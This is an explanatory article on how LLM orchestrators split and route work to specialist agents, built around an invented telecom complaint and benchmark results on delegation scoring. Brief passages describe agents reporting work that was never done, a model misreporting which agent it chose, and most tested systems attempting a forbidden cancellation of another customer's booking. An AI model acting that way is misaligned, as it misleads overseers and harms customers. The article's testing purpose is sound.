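# Routing and task-decomposition failures in LLM orchestrators

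## What an orchestrator decides and how each decision can fail

An LLM orchestrator is a large language model (LLM) that splits a user's request into parts, passes them to other AI agents and combines the results into one answer. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with its own instructions and a set of tools, which are functions it can call to look something up or change something, such as testing a phone line or issuing a refund. The agents the orchestrator calls are its specialists, and a subtask is any part of the request that it can give to one of them. Papers and product manuals also call the orchestrator a supervisor, main agent or router, and the specialists sub-agents, workers or executors.

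Developers split work this way largely to keep contexts separate. A model's context is all the text it has to work from at a given moment, and Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that everything left in the orchestrator's context competes for its attention for the rest of the session. A specialist can read dozens of files in its own context and send back a paragraph. Specialists can also work in parallel, so independent subtasks take only as long as the slowest one, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Subagents in the SDK*. The guide also gives restricted tools as a reason to use specialists. For example, an agent that reviews documents can have tools for reading but not editing, so it cannot change a document by accident.

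Many jobs don't need multiple agents. LangChain's *Multi-agent*, an overview from a company that makes agent-building software, acknowledges that a single agent with the right tools and prompt can often do about as well. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to start with one agent whenever they can. Each specialist agent adds another message that a language model has to write correctly.

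### The loop

A run of the system goes round the same few steps until the orchestrator ends it.

1. The orchestrator reads the request, the conversation so far and the list of specialists it may call.
2. It splits the request into subtasks and works out which of them depend on the result of another. It may keep some for itself.
3. It chooses a specialist. The names and descriptions that the developer wrote for the specialists are, according to LangChain, the main thing it has to go on.
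4. It writes the delegation message, the text that the specialist receives as its assignment.
5. The specialist does the work, perhaps over many tool calls, and returns an answer.
6. The orchestrator reads the answer. Either it makes another call, or it ends the run and writes the reply to the user.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how to train such systems, lists five decisions an orchestrator makes: when to start a specialist, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. The orchestrator can start several specialists at once, and *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls each such batch a wave. In the *MS-Eval* test system, only the orchestrator is allowed to signal that the whole task is done, so a run that stops too early is the orchestrator's mistake unless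 a time or step limit cut it off.

An orchestrator keeps control for the whole run and writes the reply itself, unlike two designs that look similar from outside. In routing, fixed rules or a single classification step sort the request before the work starts and don't steer it afterward. LangChain reserves the word "router" for this design, though many papers do not. In a handoff, as described in OpenAI's documentation, one agent passes the conversation to another, which then talks to the user directly and sees all earlier messages unless the developer filters them.

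### What each party can see

Most specialists start with a fresh context. In Anthropic's software, the specialist gets its own instructions, its tool definitions, any project-wide instruction file and the delegation message. It does not get the user's conversation, the orchestrator's instructions or the results of earlier tool calls by the orchestrator. If the specialist needs an error message or a decision from earlier in the conversation, the orchestrator has to include it in the delegation message. Garg, an engineer at Thoughtworks, assumed that coding guidance active in the main session would reach the specialists automatically, but found that they received it only when the orchestrator passed it on.

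The orchestrator receives only the specialist's final message, without the searches, tool results or dead ends that led to it. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement in its web search experiments. A specialist can do the work properly and then leave the result out of its final message, which LangChain lists as a common failure. By default, specialists also don't remember earlier calls, so a second call to the billing specialist includes no memory of the first.

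A *forked* specialist is an exception because it inherits the orchestrator's whole conversation. *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (Bengre and Curme, 2026) explains that specialists with a fresh context may waste effort reading files that the orchestrator has already read. In recent versions of Anthropic's software, the orchestrator can start a fork even if the developer hasn't configured anything. A tester should ask about forks before starting, because a clean delegation message proves very little about what was in a forked specialist's context.

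The user sees only the final reply. A tester needs the trace, which records every message, call and result of the run in order. The tester also needs to check the payment ledger or appointment book that the specialists were supposed to change, because the trace may contain a specialist's report of a refund that was never made.

### A customer with three problems

One invented example illustrates all the failures. A telecom company has charged a customer twice for one month, and the customer's connection keeps dropping. An engineer is due on Wednesday, and the customer writes, "If you can't fix the line remotely, please move the visit to Friday." Earlier in the conversation, the customer pasted in a full card number to help identify the payment and mentioned being out on Friday until 1 p.m.

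The orchestrator has three specialists. Billing can read payments and issue refunds. Technical support can test a line and reset it remotely. Scheduling can read and change engineers' appointments. A correct run looks like this:

| Call | When | Delegation message | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | At once | Account 20718. The customer reports two charges of £42 on 3 March, card ending 4417, for a single monthly bill. Check whether one is a duplicate. If so, refund it once and report the amount and reference. | Duplicate confirmed. Refunded £42, reference R-881. |
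| Technical support | At once, in parallel with billing | Account 20718. The connection has dropped every evening since Monday. The customer has restarted the router twice. Test the line and try a remote fix. Report whether it worked and, if not, what an engineer must do. | Not fixed. The cable outside the house has a fault. An engineer must replace it. |
| Scheduling | After technical support reports that the remote fix failed | Account 20718. Move Wednesday's engineer visit to Friday, after 1 p.m. The engineer must bring a replacement for the outside cable. Confirm the new time. | Moved to Friday, 1 to 3 p.m. Cable added to the job notes. |

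The orchestrator then replies: "We have refunded the second charge of £42. We couldn't fix your line remotely because the cable outside your house has a fault, so an engineer will come on Friday between 1 and 3 p.m. to replace it."

The billing and technical support calls can run in parallel because neither depends on the other's result. Scheduling has to wait for the technical result, which determines whether the visit should move. If the remote fix had worked, the correct run would have had two calls, and the reply would have asked whether the customer still wanted the Wednesday visit. A tester can write down the expected calls for both branches in advance and use them as a reference plan for scoring runs.

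Technical support cannot tell scheduling about the cable directly, so the orchestrator has to identify the news as relevant to scheduling and pass it on. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the orchestrator as an information bottleneck for this reason, and adds that details often get lost after several such transfers.

### Breaking the example

In every case below, the customer gets a polite, well-organised reply, and in several cases it is the correct reply word for word. The orchestrator writes that reply from the specialists' reports, so it can read equally well whether or not the work behind it was sound. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a benchmark that records only whether the system succeeded cannot show which routing decision caused a breakdown.

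*Misrouting* means sending a subtask to a specialist that lacks the ability or the permission to do it. Suppose the double charge goes to technical support. That agent has no access to payments, so it returns the general policy that duplicate charges normally go back to the card within five working days. The orchestrator then tells the customer, "Your £42 will be back on your card within five working days," although nobody has issued a refund. Misrouting can also lead to a real refund from the wrong agent. In Anthropic's software, a specialist whose definition lists no tools inherits every tool available to specialists, so a technical support agent defined this way might find and use the refund function. The customer would get the £42 and the reply would be true, so the error would be visible only in the trace, which would show that an agent that shouldn't handle payments had issued the refund.

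A *missing call* is a specialist call that the request required but the orchestrator never made. Here the orchestrator could skip technical support, treat the engineer's visit as settled and ask scheduling for Friday straight away, even though a remote reset might have fixed the line that same evening. The reply looks complete because it reports a refund and a new appointment, and the customer did mention Friday. A reader would have to check the request to see that the visit was conditional.

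A closely related decision is whether to delegate at all. *Under-delegation* is failing to call specialists when the task needs them, as when the orchestrator explains from general knowledge that evening dropouts usually come from a crowded wifi channel, without having the line tested. *Over-delegation* is calling specialists when the orchestrator could do the task alone, as when it asks billing for a refund reference that is already in the conversation. The customer will hardly notice over-delegation, except perhaps as a delay, but the company pays for the extra model calls.

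*Cross-agent leakage* occurs when information or instructions meant for one specialist appear in the delegation message to another. For example, if the orchestrator pastes the customer's messages into every call, technical support receives the full card number. The line test and the final reply are the same as they would be without the leak, but the card number is now in the context of an agent that has no use for it, and probably in that agent's logs too. Leaked instructions can do a different kind of damage, since a specialist that reads "refund the second charge" may try to do it.

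*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models write delegation messages, applies a need-only rule, under which each specialist receives exactly the information it needs for its stated job. Including more than that is leakage, and leaving out information the specialist needs is *missing context*. For example, the orchestrator might tell scheduling to move the visit to Friday after 1 p.m. but not mention the cable. Scheduling moves the visit. The reply is again the correct one, including the promise to replace the cable, because the orchestrator still has the technical report in its own context. The engineer, who has only the job notes, arrives on Friday without a cable.

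A *bundled request* puts several independent subtasks into one delegation message. The orchestrator might send technical support both the dropping line and the double charge. Technical support replies with a careful account of the line test and ends by saying that the billing issue "has been noted". The customer then reads, "We have looked into both your bill and your connection." Any bundle in this example also misroutes something, because no two of the customer's problems belong to the same specialist. But a request can be bundled without being misrouted. In the experiments of Stojanovska and colleagues, every specialist is the same kind of web searcher, so a message that asks one of them for the publication years of five books goes to a suitable agent. That message is still a bundle, and an answer that covers only four of the books can easily pass for a complete one.

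The most expensive failure for the telecom company is probably the *repeated call*, which asks again for work that a specialist has already done, with no new information and no reason to retry. Billing refunds the £42 while technical support is still testing the line. When the technical report arrives, the orchestrator rereads the customer's request, finds the double charge at the top and calls billing again. The second billing agent starts without the first one's context. It sees two charges of £42 but not the refund, which takes a day to reach the ledger, so it refunds £42 again. Both calls return success, and the customer reads "We have refunded the second charge of £42", which is true but omits the duplicate refund.

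Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026), in *Agent Mesh*, trace this danger to the retry machinery that orchestrators inherit from ordinary web services. That machinery assumes that repeating a request does no harm, or that a developer has attached a key by which the receiving system can recognise a duplicate. An agent composes its operations while it runs, so there is no place in the code where a developer could have attached the key. One remedy is to keep a record outside the agents. In Oracle's agent framework, whose documentation happens to use a customer with a double charge as its example, a log of past tool calls travels with the conversation in a handoff, so that the next agent does not make the same change again. (Asking again after a timeout is a different matter. There is a reason to retry, though the orchestrator should first find out whether the refund went through.)

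*Premature termination* is ending the run while part of the request is still undone. Technical support reports the faulty cable, and the orchestrator, which already has the refund, writes that an engineer will come on Friday to replace it without having called scheduling. The appointment is still booked for Wednesday, so the engineer comes when nobody is home. This run also contains a missing call, and a tester should decide beforehand whether to count that as one failure or two.

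A run can also stop too early even when the orchestrator has made every call needed so far. Suppose technical support has started a reset and reports that the line needs twenty minutes of monitoring before anyone can tell whether it worked. The orchestrator replies that the line "has been reset and should now be stable", and ends the run. The same mistake can happen when specialists work in the background, as they do by default in Anthropic's software. There, unless the orchestrator waits for the report, the call first returns only a notice that the specialist has started, and the report arrives in a later turn. If the orchestrator writes its reply before then, it has no result to include.

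## Writing the expected plan and scoring calls against it

If the trace of the telecom run shows two calls to billing, a tester needs a reference plan written before the run to count the second as an error. Scoring only the final answers is not enough, because *DecisionBench* (2026) found nearly equal answer quality across set-ups that differed widely in how well they chose specialists.

### What goes into a reference plan

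For the customer with three problems, the plan fits in a small table.

| Subtask | Specialist | Must come after | Required when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the two £42 charges and refund a duplicate | Billing | Nothing | Always |
| Test the line and try a remote fix | Technical support | Nothing | Always |
| Move the visit to Friday and add the cable to the job notes | Scheduling | Technical support's report | The remote fix failed |

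The first two subtasks can run in parallel, but the tester has to decide whether the plan requires it. An orchestrator that calls billing, waits, and then calls technical support gets the same refund and the same appointment a few minutes later. If the company cares about those minutes, the tester should score the wait as a fault. Otherwise, the tester should accept sequential calls in either order.

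The third row is awkward to score because only some runs require the call. The simplest solution is to make two test cases, one in which the simulated line never recovers after a remote reset and one in which it does.

A test set also needs requests for which the correct number of calls is zero, such as "What was my refund reference?" when the reference is already in the conversation. Without them, the scoring would never penalize an orchestrator for delegating everything. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) quotes a prompt with usable rules for marking such requests. The orchestrator keeps a subtask if its own next step has to wait for the result, or if the subtask is closely tied to the rest of the work or too difficult to hand over well. It delegates well-defined subtasks that can run in parallel with its own work.

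Those rules are about speed, and they make sense only when the orchestrator could do the work itself. The telecom orchestrator has no tool for testing a line, so it must call technical support even though everything else waits for the answer. A tester should therefore check tools and permissions first, then apply those rules only to the subtasks the orchestrator could do alone.

Ding and colleagues offer a fully worked method in MS-Eval. They annotated 166 office tasks from eight settings, including course management, online retail and rail travel. They judged that the orchestrator should delegate in 89 of the tasks and was efficient enough alone in the other 77. Each plan sets out when to start a batch of specialists, which types to use and what each one does. The annotators followed two principles: create as many opportunities for parallel work as possible, and give exploratory reading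 to specialists so that it doesn't fill the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator in these tests has the tools to do every task itself, so a task "needs" delegation only in the sense that the annotators expected delegation to give a better result.

One of their tasks comes from a PhD student who wants a spreadsheet and a slide deck surveying five papers on language models. The plan has nine specialist calls in three waves:

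1. Two specialists work in parallel. One reads web pages on how to structure a survey, and the other searches for candidate papers. The orchestrator then picks exactly five.
2. Five specialists read one paper each. The orchestrator checks that each paper appears once and computes the statistics.
3. One specialist writes the spreadsheet and another the slides, both from the same data.

The plan also covers what the orchestrator does between calls. Before the first wave, it must confirm that its tools can open the papers' source text. If they can't, it must report the problem and stop without delegating anything. In the second wave, each delegation message must give the paper's identifier and title, because a specialist with a fresh context can't tell what "paper row 3" means. Only one specialist may write each file, since two writing at once would overwrite each other's work. The delegation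 scores count only who was asked to do what, so they leave out most of these conditions.

### Matching calls by function

Two rates measure the decision to delegate at all:

$$\text{under-delegation rate} = \frac{\text{tasks that needed delegation but got none}}{\text{all tasks that needed delegation}}$$

$$\text{over-delegation rate} = \frac{\text{tasks that needed no delegation but got some}}{\text{all tasks that needed no delegation}}$$

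A single call to any specialist other than a planning agent counts as delegation, so an orchestrator that calls one wrong specialist isn't counted as under-delegating. The under-delegation and over-delegation rates also have to be reported together, because an orchestrator can bring the first to zero by always delegating and the second to zero by never delegating.

The finer scores compare the calls with the plan. Ding and colleagues have a model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, label each expected and actual specialist by function. Comparing names would be too strict, because a general "coder" and a specialised "office report builder" can both write the same spreadsheet. The 24 labels include reading scholarly papers, reading emails and writing a presentation. Specialists in the same wave that work on the same subtask are merged into one unit, so sending three readers where the plan has two doesn't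 lower the orchestrator's score. An algorithm then pairs expected units with delegated ones, one to one, making as many pairs as it can.

For task t, let G be the number of expected units, E the number of delegated units and m the number of pairs. The scores add these up over all tasks before dividing:

$$P = \frac{\sum_t m_t}{\sum_t E_t} \qquad R = \frac{\sum_t m_t}{\sum_t G_t} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

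Precision, P, is the share of delegated units that the plan called for. Recall, R, is the share of planned units that the orchestrator delegated. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. Counts are summed across tasks before the scores are calculated, so tasks with more units have more weight.

Suppose the telecom customer also asks for a copy of the March bill, which makes four expected units. The orchestrator delegates six: the refund, the line test, the new appointment, a search for local outages, a review of a year's payments and a list of engineers' free slots. The first three match expected units, but the orchestrator omits the bill, so precision is 3/6 = 0.50, recall is 3/4 = 0.75 and F1 is 0.60.

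F1 treats every unmatched unit alike. Suppose the orchestrator makes all three correct calls for the original three-part request and then, in a later wave, asks billing for the refund again. Precision falls to 3/4, recall stays at 1 and F1 is 0.86. A harmless extra search for outages would give the same F1, although the second refund costs the company £42. If both refund calls fall in the same wave, they merge into one unit and F1 is 1.

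The formula also has no term for order. One task asks for course information and then three files. GLM-5.3 ran the specialists in parallel, as the plan specified, and finished in 23 steps, compared with 36 for a single agent. On the same task, GPT-5.6-Sol called four specialists one after another and took 63 steps, compared with 25 for its single-agent run. Hit scores may not reflect this difference, because four suitable specialists match four units whether they run in parallel or in sequence.

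### Results for eight models

Ding and colleagues ran each model twice on every task, once as an orchestrator with specialists and once as a single agent. The last column below shows how many percentage points the success rate rose or fell with specialists available.

| Orchestrator | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | F1 | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 51.1% | +4.2 |
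| Qwen-3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 47.6% | +10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 16.8% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 41.0% | −21.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 37.0% | +1.2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 34.1% | +10.2 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31.4% | −4.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 15.5% | +3.6 |

Across these eight models, agreement with the expected plan is a poor guide to whether specialists helped. GPT-5.6-Sol delegated in 72 of the 77 tasks that didn't need delegation, and Kimi-K3 delegated nothing in 45 of the 89 tasks that did. GPT-5.6-Sol has the higher F1, but its success fell the most with specialists, while Kimi-K3's rose as much as any model's.

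The error rates also depend on more than the model. Every orchestrator received a prompt with rules and examples for delegating, and a different prompt might well have shifted both. All eight ran in Kimi-Code, a harness from Moonshot, which also makes Kimi-K3. Each used its vendor's default reasoning setting, which was medium for GPT-5.6-Sol and maximum for Kimi-K3. A company choosing a model should rerun the comparison with its own prompt and specialists.

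A separate experiment on DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 varied the specialists. The general set had one agent for reading and one for writing. The specialised set had four readers, for academic papers, company data, financial markets and the web, and two writers, for office documents and for outside services such as calendars. Specialised agents raised F1 from 27.1% to 47.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from more delegation. Recall rose from 18.8% to 56.2%, while precision fell from 48.0% to 41.0%. Under-delegation dropped from 52.8% to 16.8%, but over-delegation rose from 9.0% to 57.1%. Both rates are worth checking when splitting or redescribing specialists as a repair, because F1 alone would not show the rise in over-delegation.

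Forcing the orchestrator to consult a planning agent first had a similar effect. Still with the general specialists, F1 was 44.1% and over-delegation was 61.0%. The runs with delegation did worse than the single agent on success, steps and cost.

The researchers also appended the annotated plan to the request and told the orchestrator to follow it. F1 rose to 92.5%, again with general specialists, but the orchestrator succeeded no more often than the single agent. Going by the published ratios, on the tasks it solved with delegation, the orchestrator cost more than three times as much as the single agent and needed about 13% fewer steps, counting only the slowest specialist in each wave.

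### What the combined index hides

MS-Eval's headline number is the MSQ index, which multiplies F1 by the average of three comparisons with the single agent:

$$\text{MSQ} = F_1 \times \frac{U_{\text{success}} + U_{\text{steps}} + U_{\text{cost}}}{3}$$

Each U is a share that compares the orchestrator with the single agent. For success, U is the orchestrator's rate divided by the sum of the two rates, so 50% means a tie. For steps and cost, the numerator is the single agent's figure, so a higher U is still better for the orchestrator. The success comparison covers only tasks in which the orchestrator delegated, and the step and cost comparisons cover only the tasks in that group that it solved.

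An orchestrator that followed every plan exactly and tied with the single agent on everything would score only 50%, so GLM-5.3's top score of 24.6% doesn't mean that it delegated correctly a quarter of the time.

The index, MSQ, mostly measures agreement with the annotators, because F1 varies more across the eight models (15.5% to 51.1%) than the average of the three shares does (38.0% to 52.6%). Kimi-K3 was the only model that beat its single-agent version on success, steps and cost together, yet its MSQ of 17.9% is lower than DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731's 20.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 cost more than its single-agent version, with no change in success. A team choosing between these two models would be better off comparing the index's components than the index itself.

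### Whether there is one right plan

Many requests have several good plans, and scoring against only one of them penalizes the others. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticizes evaluators that rely on a single reference path for this reason. Matching by function only partly solves this problem. An orchestrator can use more specialists than the plan, or different types, without losing points, but it still loses points if it divides the work differently or does the work itself.

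Ding and colleagues describe such a case. The plan for another survey task had parallel readers followed by writers, but MiniMax-M3 did everything itself, which counts as under-delegation when scored against the plan. It added some checks along the way and finished successfully in 48 steps, while its single-agent run had failed at the 100-step limit.

Such cases may be common. The researchers counted 625 runs in which the orchestrator did better than the single agent, by solving a task the single agent failed or by solving it in fewer steps or at lower cost. In 305 of those runs, the orchestrator called no specialist, so much of the benefit credited to orchestration came from an orchestrator working alone under a different prompt. Some of those tasks needed no specialist according to the plan, so the count doesn't measure how often the annotations were wrong.

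The annotations also revealed wasted steps. In a literature review task, the plan was for five specialists to read in parallel and for the orchestrator to write the short report. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 called the five readers, then called a sixth specialist to write the report. That specialist took 70 of the run's 97 steps, while the single agent completed the whole task in 51. Without the plan, a tester would probably have found the sixth call reasonable.

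The strongest evidence about the plans is that giving them to the orchestrator didn't raise success for the one model tested, as it should have if they described the best way to get a task right. The run took fewer steps but cost far more, as one would expect from plans written to maximise parallel work. The objection about parallelism is therefore largely correct. These plans are a sensible standard for a company that will pay for speed. A company that pays per call and can wait should annotate its own requests on other principles, and would probably move some of the 89 tasks into the other group.

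A tester can estimate how much time parallel work would save before building it into a plan. *OrchBench* (2026) represents a task as a graph of subtasks and their dependencies, and uses this measure:

$$k_{99} = \min\{k : T_k \le C + 0.01\,(W - C)\}$$

Here W is the time one worker needs for all the subtasks, C is the time the longest chain of dependent subtasks takes, and T with subscript k is the time k workers need. The result is the smallest number of workers that achieves 99% of the possible saving. If billing takes two minutes, technical support five and scheduling one, then W is 8 and C is 6, the total for technical support and scheduling. Two workers finish in six minutes, which saves the maximum of two minutes, so the result is two. *OrchBench* scores an orchestrator's plan by simulating it on such a graph, so any plan that respects the dependencies is judged on its merits. The simulation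 tests only the plan, and a real specialist may still do its part badly.

*AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, builds its reference from at least two successful runs of the same task. It merges equivalent steps into a branching graph in which every complete path is a known solution, and it never scores a run against a graph that includes that run. This method suits a team with many logged runs and a reliable test of success. In the telecom case, a run with a duplicate refund could enter the reference as a known solution if the team's test checked only the reply.

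### Checking each property of the calls separately

A tester can also skip the complete plan and write down only the conditions a run must meet. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) does this for 555 business tasks in areas such as retail, travel and payments. It uses six families of checks, and each task includes only those that apply. The table adds an example of each family for the telecom customer whose line can't be fixed remotely.

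| Check | How it works | Telecom version | Tasks using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required calls | Each listed call must succeed at least the listed number of times | Billing, technical support and scheduling, once each | 529 |
| Arguments | Named values must be correct in the call | £42, account 20718 | 493 |
| Order | Listed calls must come in sequence, usually with others allowed between them | Technical support before scheduling | 164 |
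| Reply | A model judge reads only the instruction, the criteria and the visible replies | Reports the refund, the fault and the new time | 402 |
| Final state | Named records must have the right values after the run | One refund in the ledger, visit on Friday | 180 |
| Prohibitions | No forbidden call or argument, even if the tool rejects it, and no change to protected records | No refund call by technical support | 165 |

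A run passes only if every check for its task passes. It fails if a required refund is missing, even if the reply is well worded, and it fails if the system made a forbidden call, even if the final ledger is correct. The result of each check remains available, so a developer can see which one failed. Sixteen systems passed between 64.3% (Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B and GPT-4.1 Nano) and 83.6% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the tasks.

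On the tasks with a reply check, the sixteen systems produced 5,592 runs with an acceptable reply. Of those, 650, about one in nine, failed another check. In 508 of the 650, a required call was missing or was made too few times, in 399 an argument was wrong, and many runs had both problems.

In one such run, an agent completed a $15.50 checkout twice. The run passed the checks on the reply, the required calls and their order, because the call check only sets a minimum number of calls. Only the state check failed, because the loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. To catch repeated calls, a tester needs either a check of the final records or an explicit maximum number of calls.

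Prohibitions need to cover attempts as well as results. In another task, a user asked to reschedule an appointment that belonged to a different customer. Thirteen of the sixteen systems tried to cancel the existing booking. The software refused every time, so no record changed, and the judge still accepted the replies of twelve of the thirteen. An orchestrator that made similar attempts would do damage if it called a specialist with looser permissions.

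An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so a high pass rate on prohibitions is little evidence by itself that an agent can do the task. On the 165 tasks with prohibitions, the systems respected every prohibition in 91.2% of runs but passed every check in only 66.8%.

This method can't check a condition that nobody wrote down. Banerjee and colleagues had an auditor judge 16 runs without seeing the automatic results. The auditor and the automatic checks agreed on 14. In one of the other two, an agent recorded three payments of $55, the last after the user had asked only for a receipt. The run passed because no check limited the number of payments. The other was a constructed case with an extra $1 transfer between two accounts, and no check covered their balances. The researchers chose these runs to probe the limits of the checks, so 14 out of 16 should not be read as an estimate of general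 accuracy.

Separate checks suit requests that move money, change records or involve permissions, where a run must meet a few important conditions but can take any route that meets them. This flexibility also addresses the objection about alternative plans. But the benchmark applies the checks to tool calls and doesn't grade which specialist received a subtask. To test an orchestrator, a tester would have to treat each specialist call as a required or forbidden call and fields in the delegation message as its arguments. Exact values such as an account number are then easy to check. It is harder to check whether the whole message contains what the specialist needs, and PerspectiveGap scores that separately.

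Both methods benefit from repeated runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over three rounds of the benchmark, but it succeeded all three times on only 78.2% of the tasks.

### Scoring the trace with a rubric

Some orchestrators create their specialists during the run, so a tester can't list the expected ones in advance. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests such systems on 400 examples of eight tasks, including web research, diagnosing software failures and writing long surveys. The orchestrator chooses each specialist's role, model and tools. A model judge then reads the trace and gives three scores from 0 to 100, for splitting the task, for creating and instructing specialists, and for combining their results. The researchers tell the judge to ignore whether the final answer is correct.

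The rubric is specific enough to copy. An orchestrator scores well on splitting the task if it finds a few meaningful parts and recognises which depend on others. It scores poorly if it writes something like "analyze everything" or lists the same part twice under different names. When assigning work, it should give specialists distinct roles and concrete, limited tasks. When combining results, it should compare reports and resolve contradictions, and it loses marks for trusting one specialist uncritically or finishing before it has used the evidence. Across ten orchestrator models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude-Sonnet-4-6, scores were lowest for combining results.

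To check the judge, a person scored 50 traces from each task. The correlation between the person's scores and the judge's was 0.79 for splitting, 0.77 for delegation and 0.73 for combining. That is good enough to compare the average scores of two versions of a system over many runs, but not to decide whether a particular run passed. The correlation would also be just as high if the judge scored every run ten points too high.

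The rubric is also biased towards delegation. Gao and colleagues forbid the orchestrator to use tools or answer by itself, and they instruct the judge to penalise missing delegation. This makes sense for a benchmark of delegation, but it leaves over-delegation almost unmeasured. A tester who uses the rubric for an orchestrator with its own tools should add that the orchestrator is correct to do a small task itself.

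A judge can also reject a valid plan because it differs from the reference. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) guards against this by telling the judge to mark a plan wrong only if it has a defect that would stop it from working, such as a missing prerequisite or a step that uses a result not yet produced. On 54 plans that people had marked as correct but different from the reference, Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts matched the human ones 92.6% of the time, about the same as its 92.2% overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched human verdicts in only 78.6% of all cases, so a tester should compare any judge with human verdicts before relying on it.

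Rubrics are most useful for open-ended work such as research, where nobody can list the right calls in advance and a weak plan hurts quality or speed more than it wastes money. The telecom company could use one to compare how well two versions of its orchestrator split complicated complaints. It should still fail any run that issues a second refund, however highly the judge rates the plan.

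## Testing the choice of specialist

A tester can use a reference plan to see that the double charge went to technical support instead of billing. To find out why, the tester needs requests that each trigger only one possible cause, and the possible causes depend on how the system chooses a specialist.

### How the choice is made

In the simplest design, a language model picks a specialist after reading the request and every specialist's name and description. Many systems add steps that need less computation. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM orchestrator for IT operations that tries keyword rules first and calls a model only when no rule matches. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) describes an assistant that explains medical results.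 A model labels each request with up to four of 29 intents, such as looking up a result or recommending a supplement, and a fixed table maps each intent to an agent. When there are hundreds of specialists, a search step may first cut the list to a few candidates.

Any of these steps can fail while the others work, so a tester should log each one's output: the rule that fired, the intents, the shortlist and the final choice. If the right specialist never reached the shortlist, rewriting the prompt for the final choice won't help.

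### Overlapping descriptions and misleading words

In *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science*, Acharya, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a research assistant for chemists who study catalysts. The system runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, and its orchestrator chooses among six agents. They sent the orchestrator 20 requests meant for each agent, and it chose correctly for 108 of the 120, or 90%. The literature review agent received all 20 of its requests, but the simulation agent received only 15.

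The researchers attribute the errors to the wording of the requests. One request for a statistical analysis of particle sizes from tracking results went to the data analysis agent because of the word "analysis", although particle tracking belongs to the segmentation agent. The word "job" probably caused other errors. The simulation, segmentation and uncertainty agents all submit batch jobs to the cloud, so the word doesn't help to choose between them. A couple of simulation requests went to no agent.

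To check for this, a tester can list words that appear in more than one specialist's description, and words that mean different things to different specialists. For each word, the tester then writes two requests that are identical except that one uses the word and the other replaces it with a synonym. "There's a line on my bill I don't recognise" and "There's an item on my bill I don't recognise" should both go to billing. If the first regularly goes to technical support and the second doesn't, the word "line" is the cause.

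The result of a test depends partly on who writes the requests. Acharya and colleagues had two language models write the requests from the agents' own prompts, so they probably share more vocabulary with the agents' descriptions than real users' messages would. They also identified the chosen agent by asking the system to name it in the reply. It is safer to get the agent's name from the trace, because a model can misreport what it did.

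Keyword rules are more exposed to misleading words than models are. In a 26-case test by Chen and colleagues, rules that matched surface flags failed every misleading case, while routers that read the task description passed them all. Siddharth and colleagues found the same weakness in the IBM system, using 351 requests:

| Request type | Requests |
|---|---|
| Schema mapping (matching data fields between products) | 289 |
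| Data query | 30 |
| Chart | 29 |
| Trace pruning (deleting stored records to save money) | 3 |

One evaluation of a router compared its keyword rules alone, a model alone (Llama-3.3-70B) and the deployed combination of the two. Many data queries begin with words such as "Show me", and the rules either sent these to the chart agent or didn't match them. The model alone routed most of them correctly. In the combined router, a rule that fires overrides the model, so it routed data queries less accurately than the model alone. A tester can find such cases by running the model on requests that a rule has already settled, then reading the ones where the two disagree.

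Some of the rules' apparent mistakes may be labelling errors. The program that generated these requests also assigned the correct agent to each, with no human annotator, and some requests are ambiguous. One that begins "Display distribution", for example, could reasonably go to a chart agent. A person should check the labels of ambiguous requests before anyone changes the router.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

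Almost all of the 289 schema mapping requests start with "map", and one keyword rule matches them. The rules alone therefore scored above 90% accuracy while almost never routing a data query correctly. A router that always chose schema mapping would be right for 289 of the 351 requests, or 82%.

*Macro-F1* corrects for this by scoring each specialist separately and then taking a plain average, so that a rare kind of request counts as much as a common one. For specialist c among K specialists:

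$$F_{1,c} = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c} \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} F_{1,c}$$

F1 for a specialist is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of requests correctly sent to it, FP the number wrongly sent to it, and FN the number that should have been sent to it but weren't. For a router that always chooses schema mapping, these are 289, 62 and 0, so schema mapping gets an F1 of 578/640, or 0.90. The other three specialists get zero, so macro-F1, the average across all four, is 0.90/4, or 0.23. The model alone had a macro-F1 of 0.83 and an accuracy of 94.3%. MS-Eval's pooled F1 doesn't penalize a router in this way for always choosing the same specialist.

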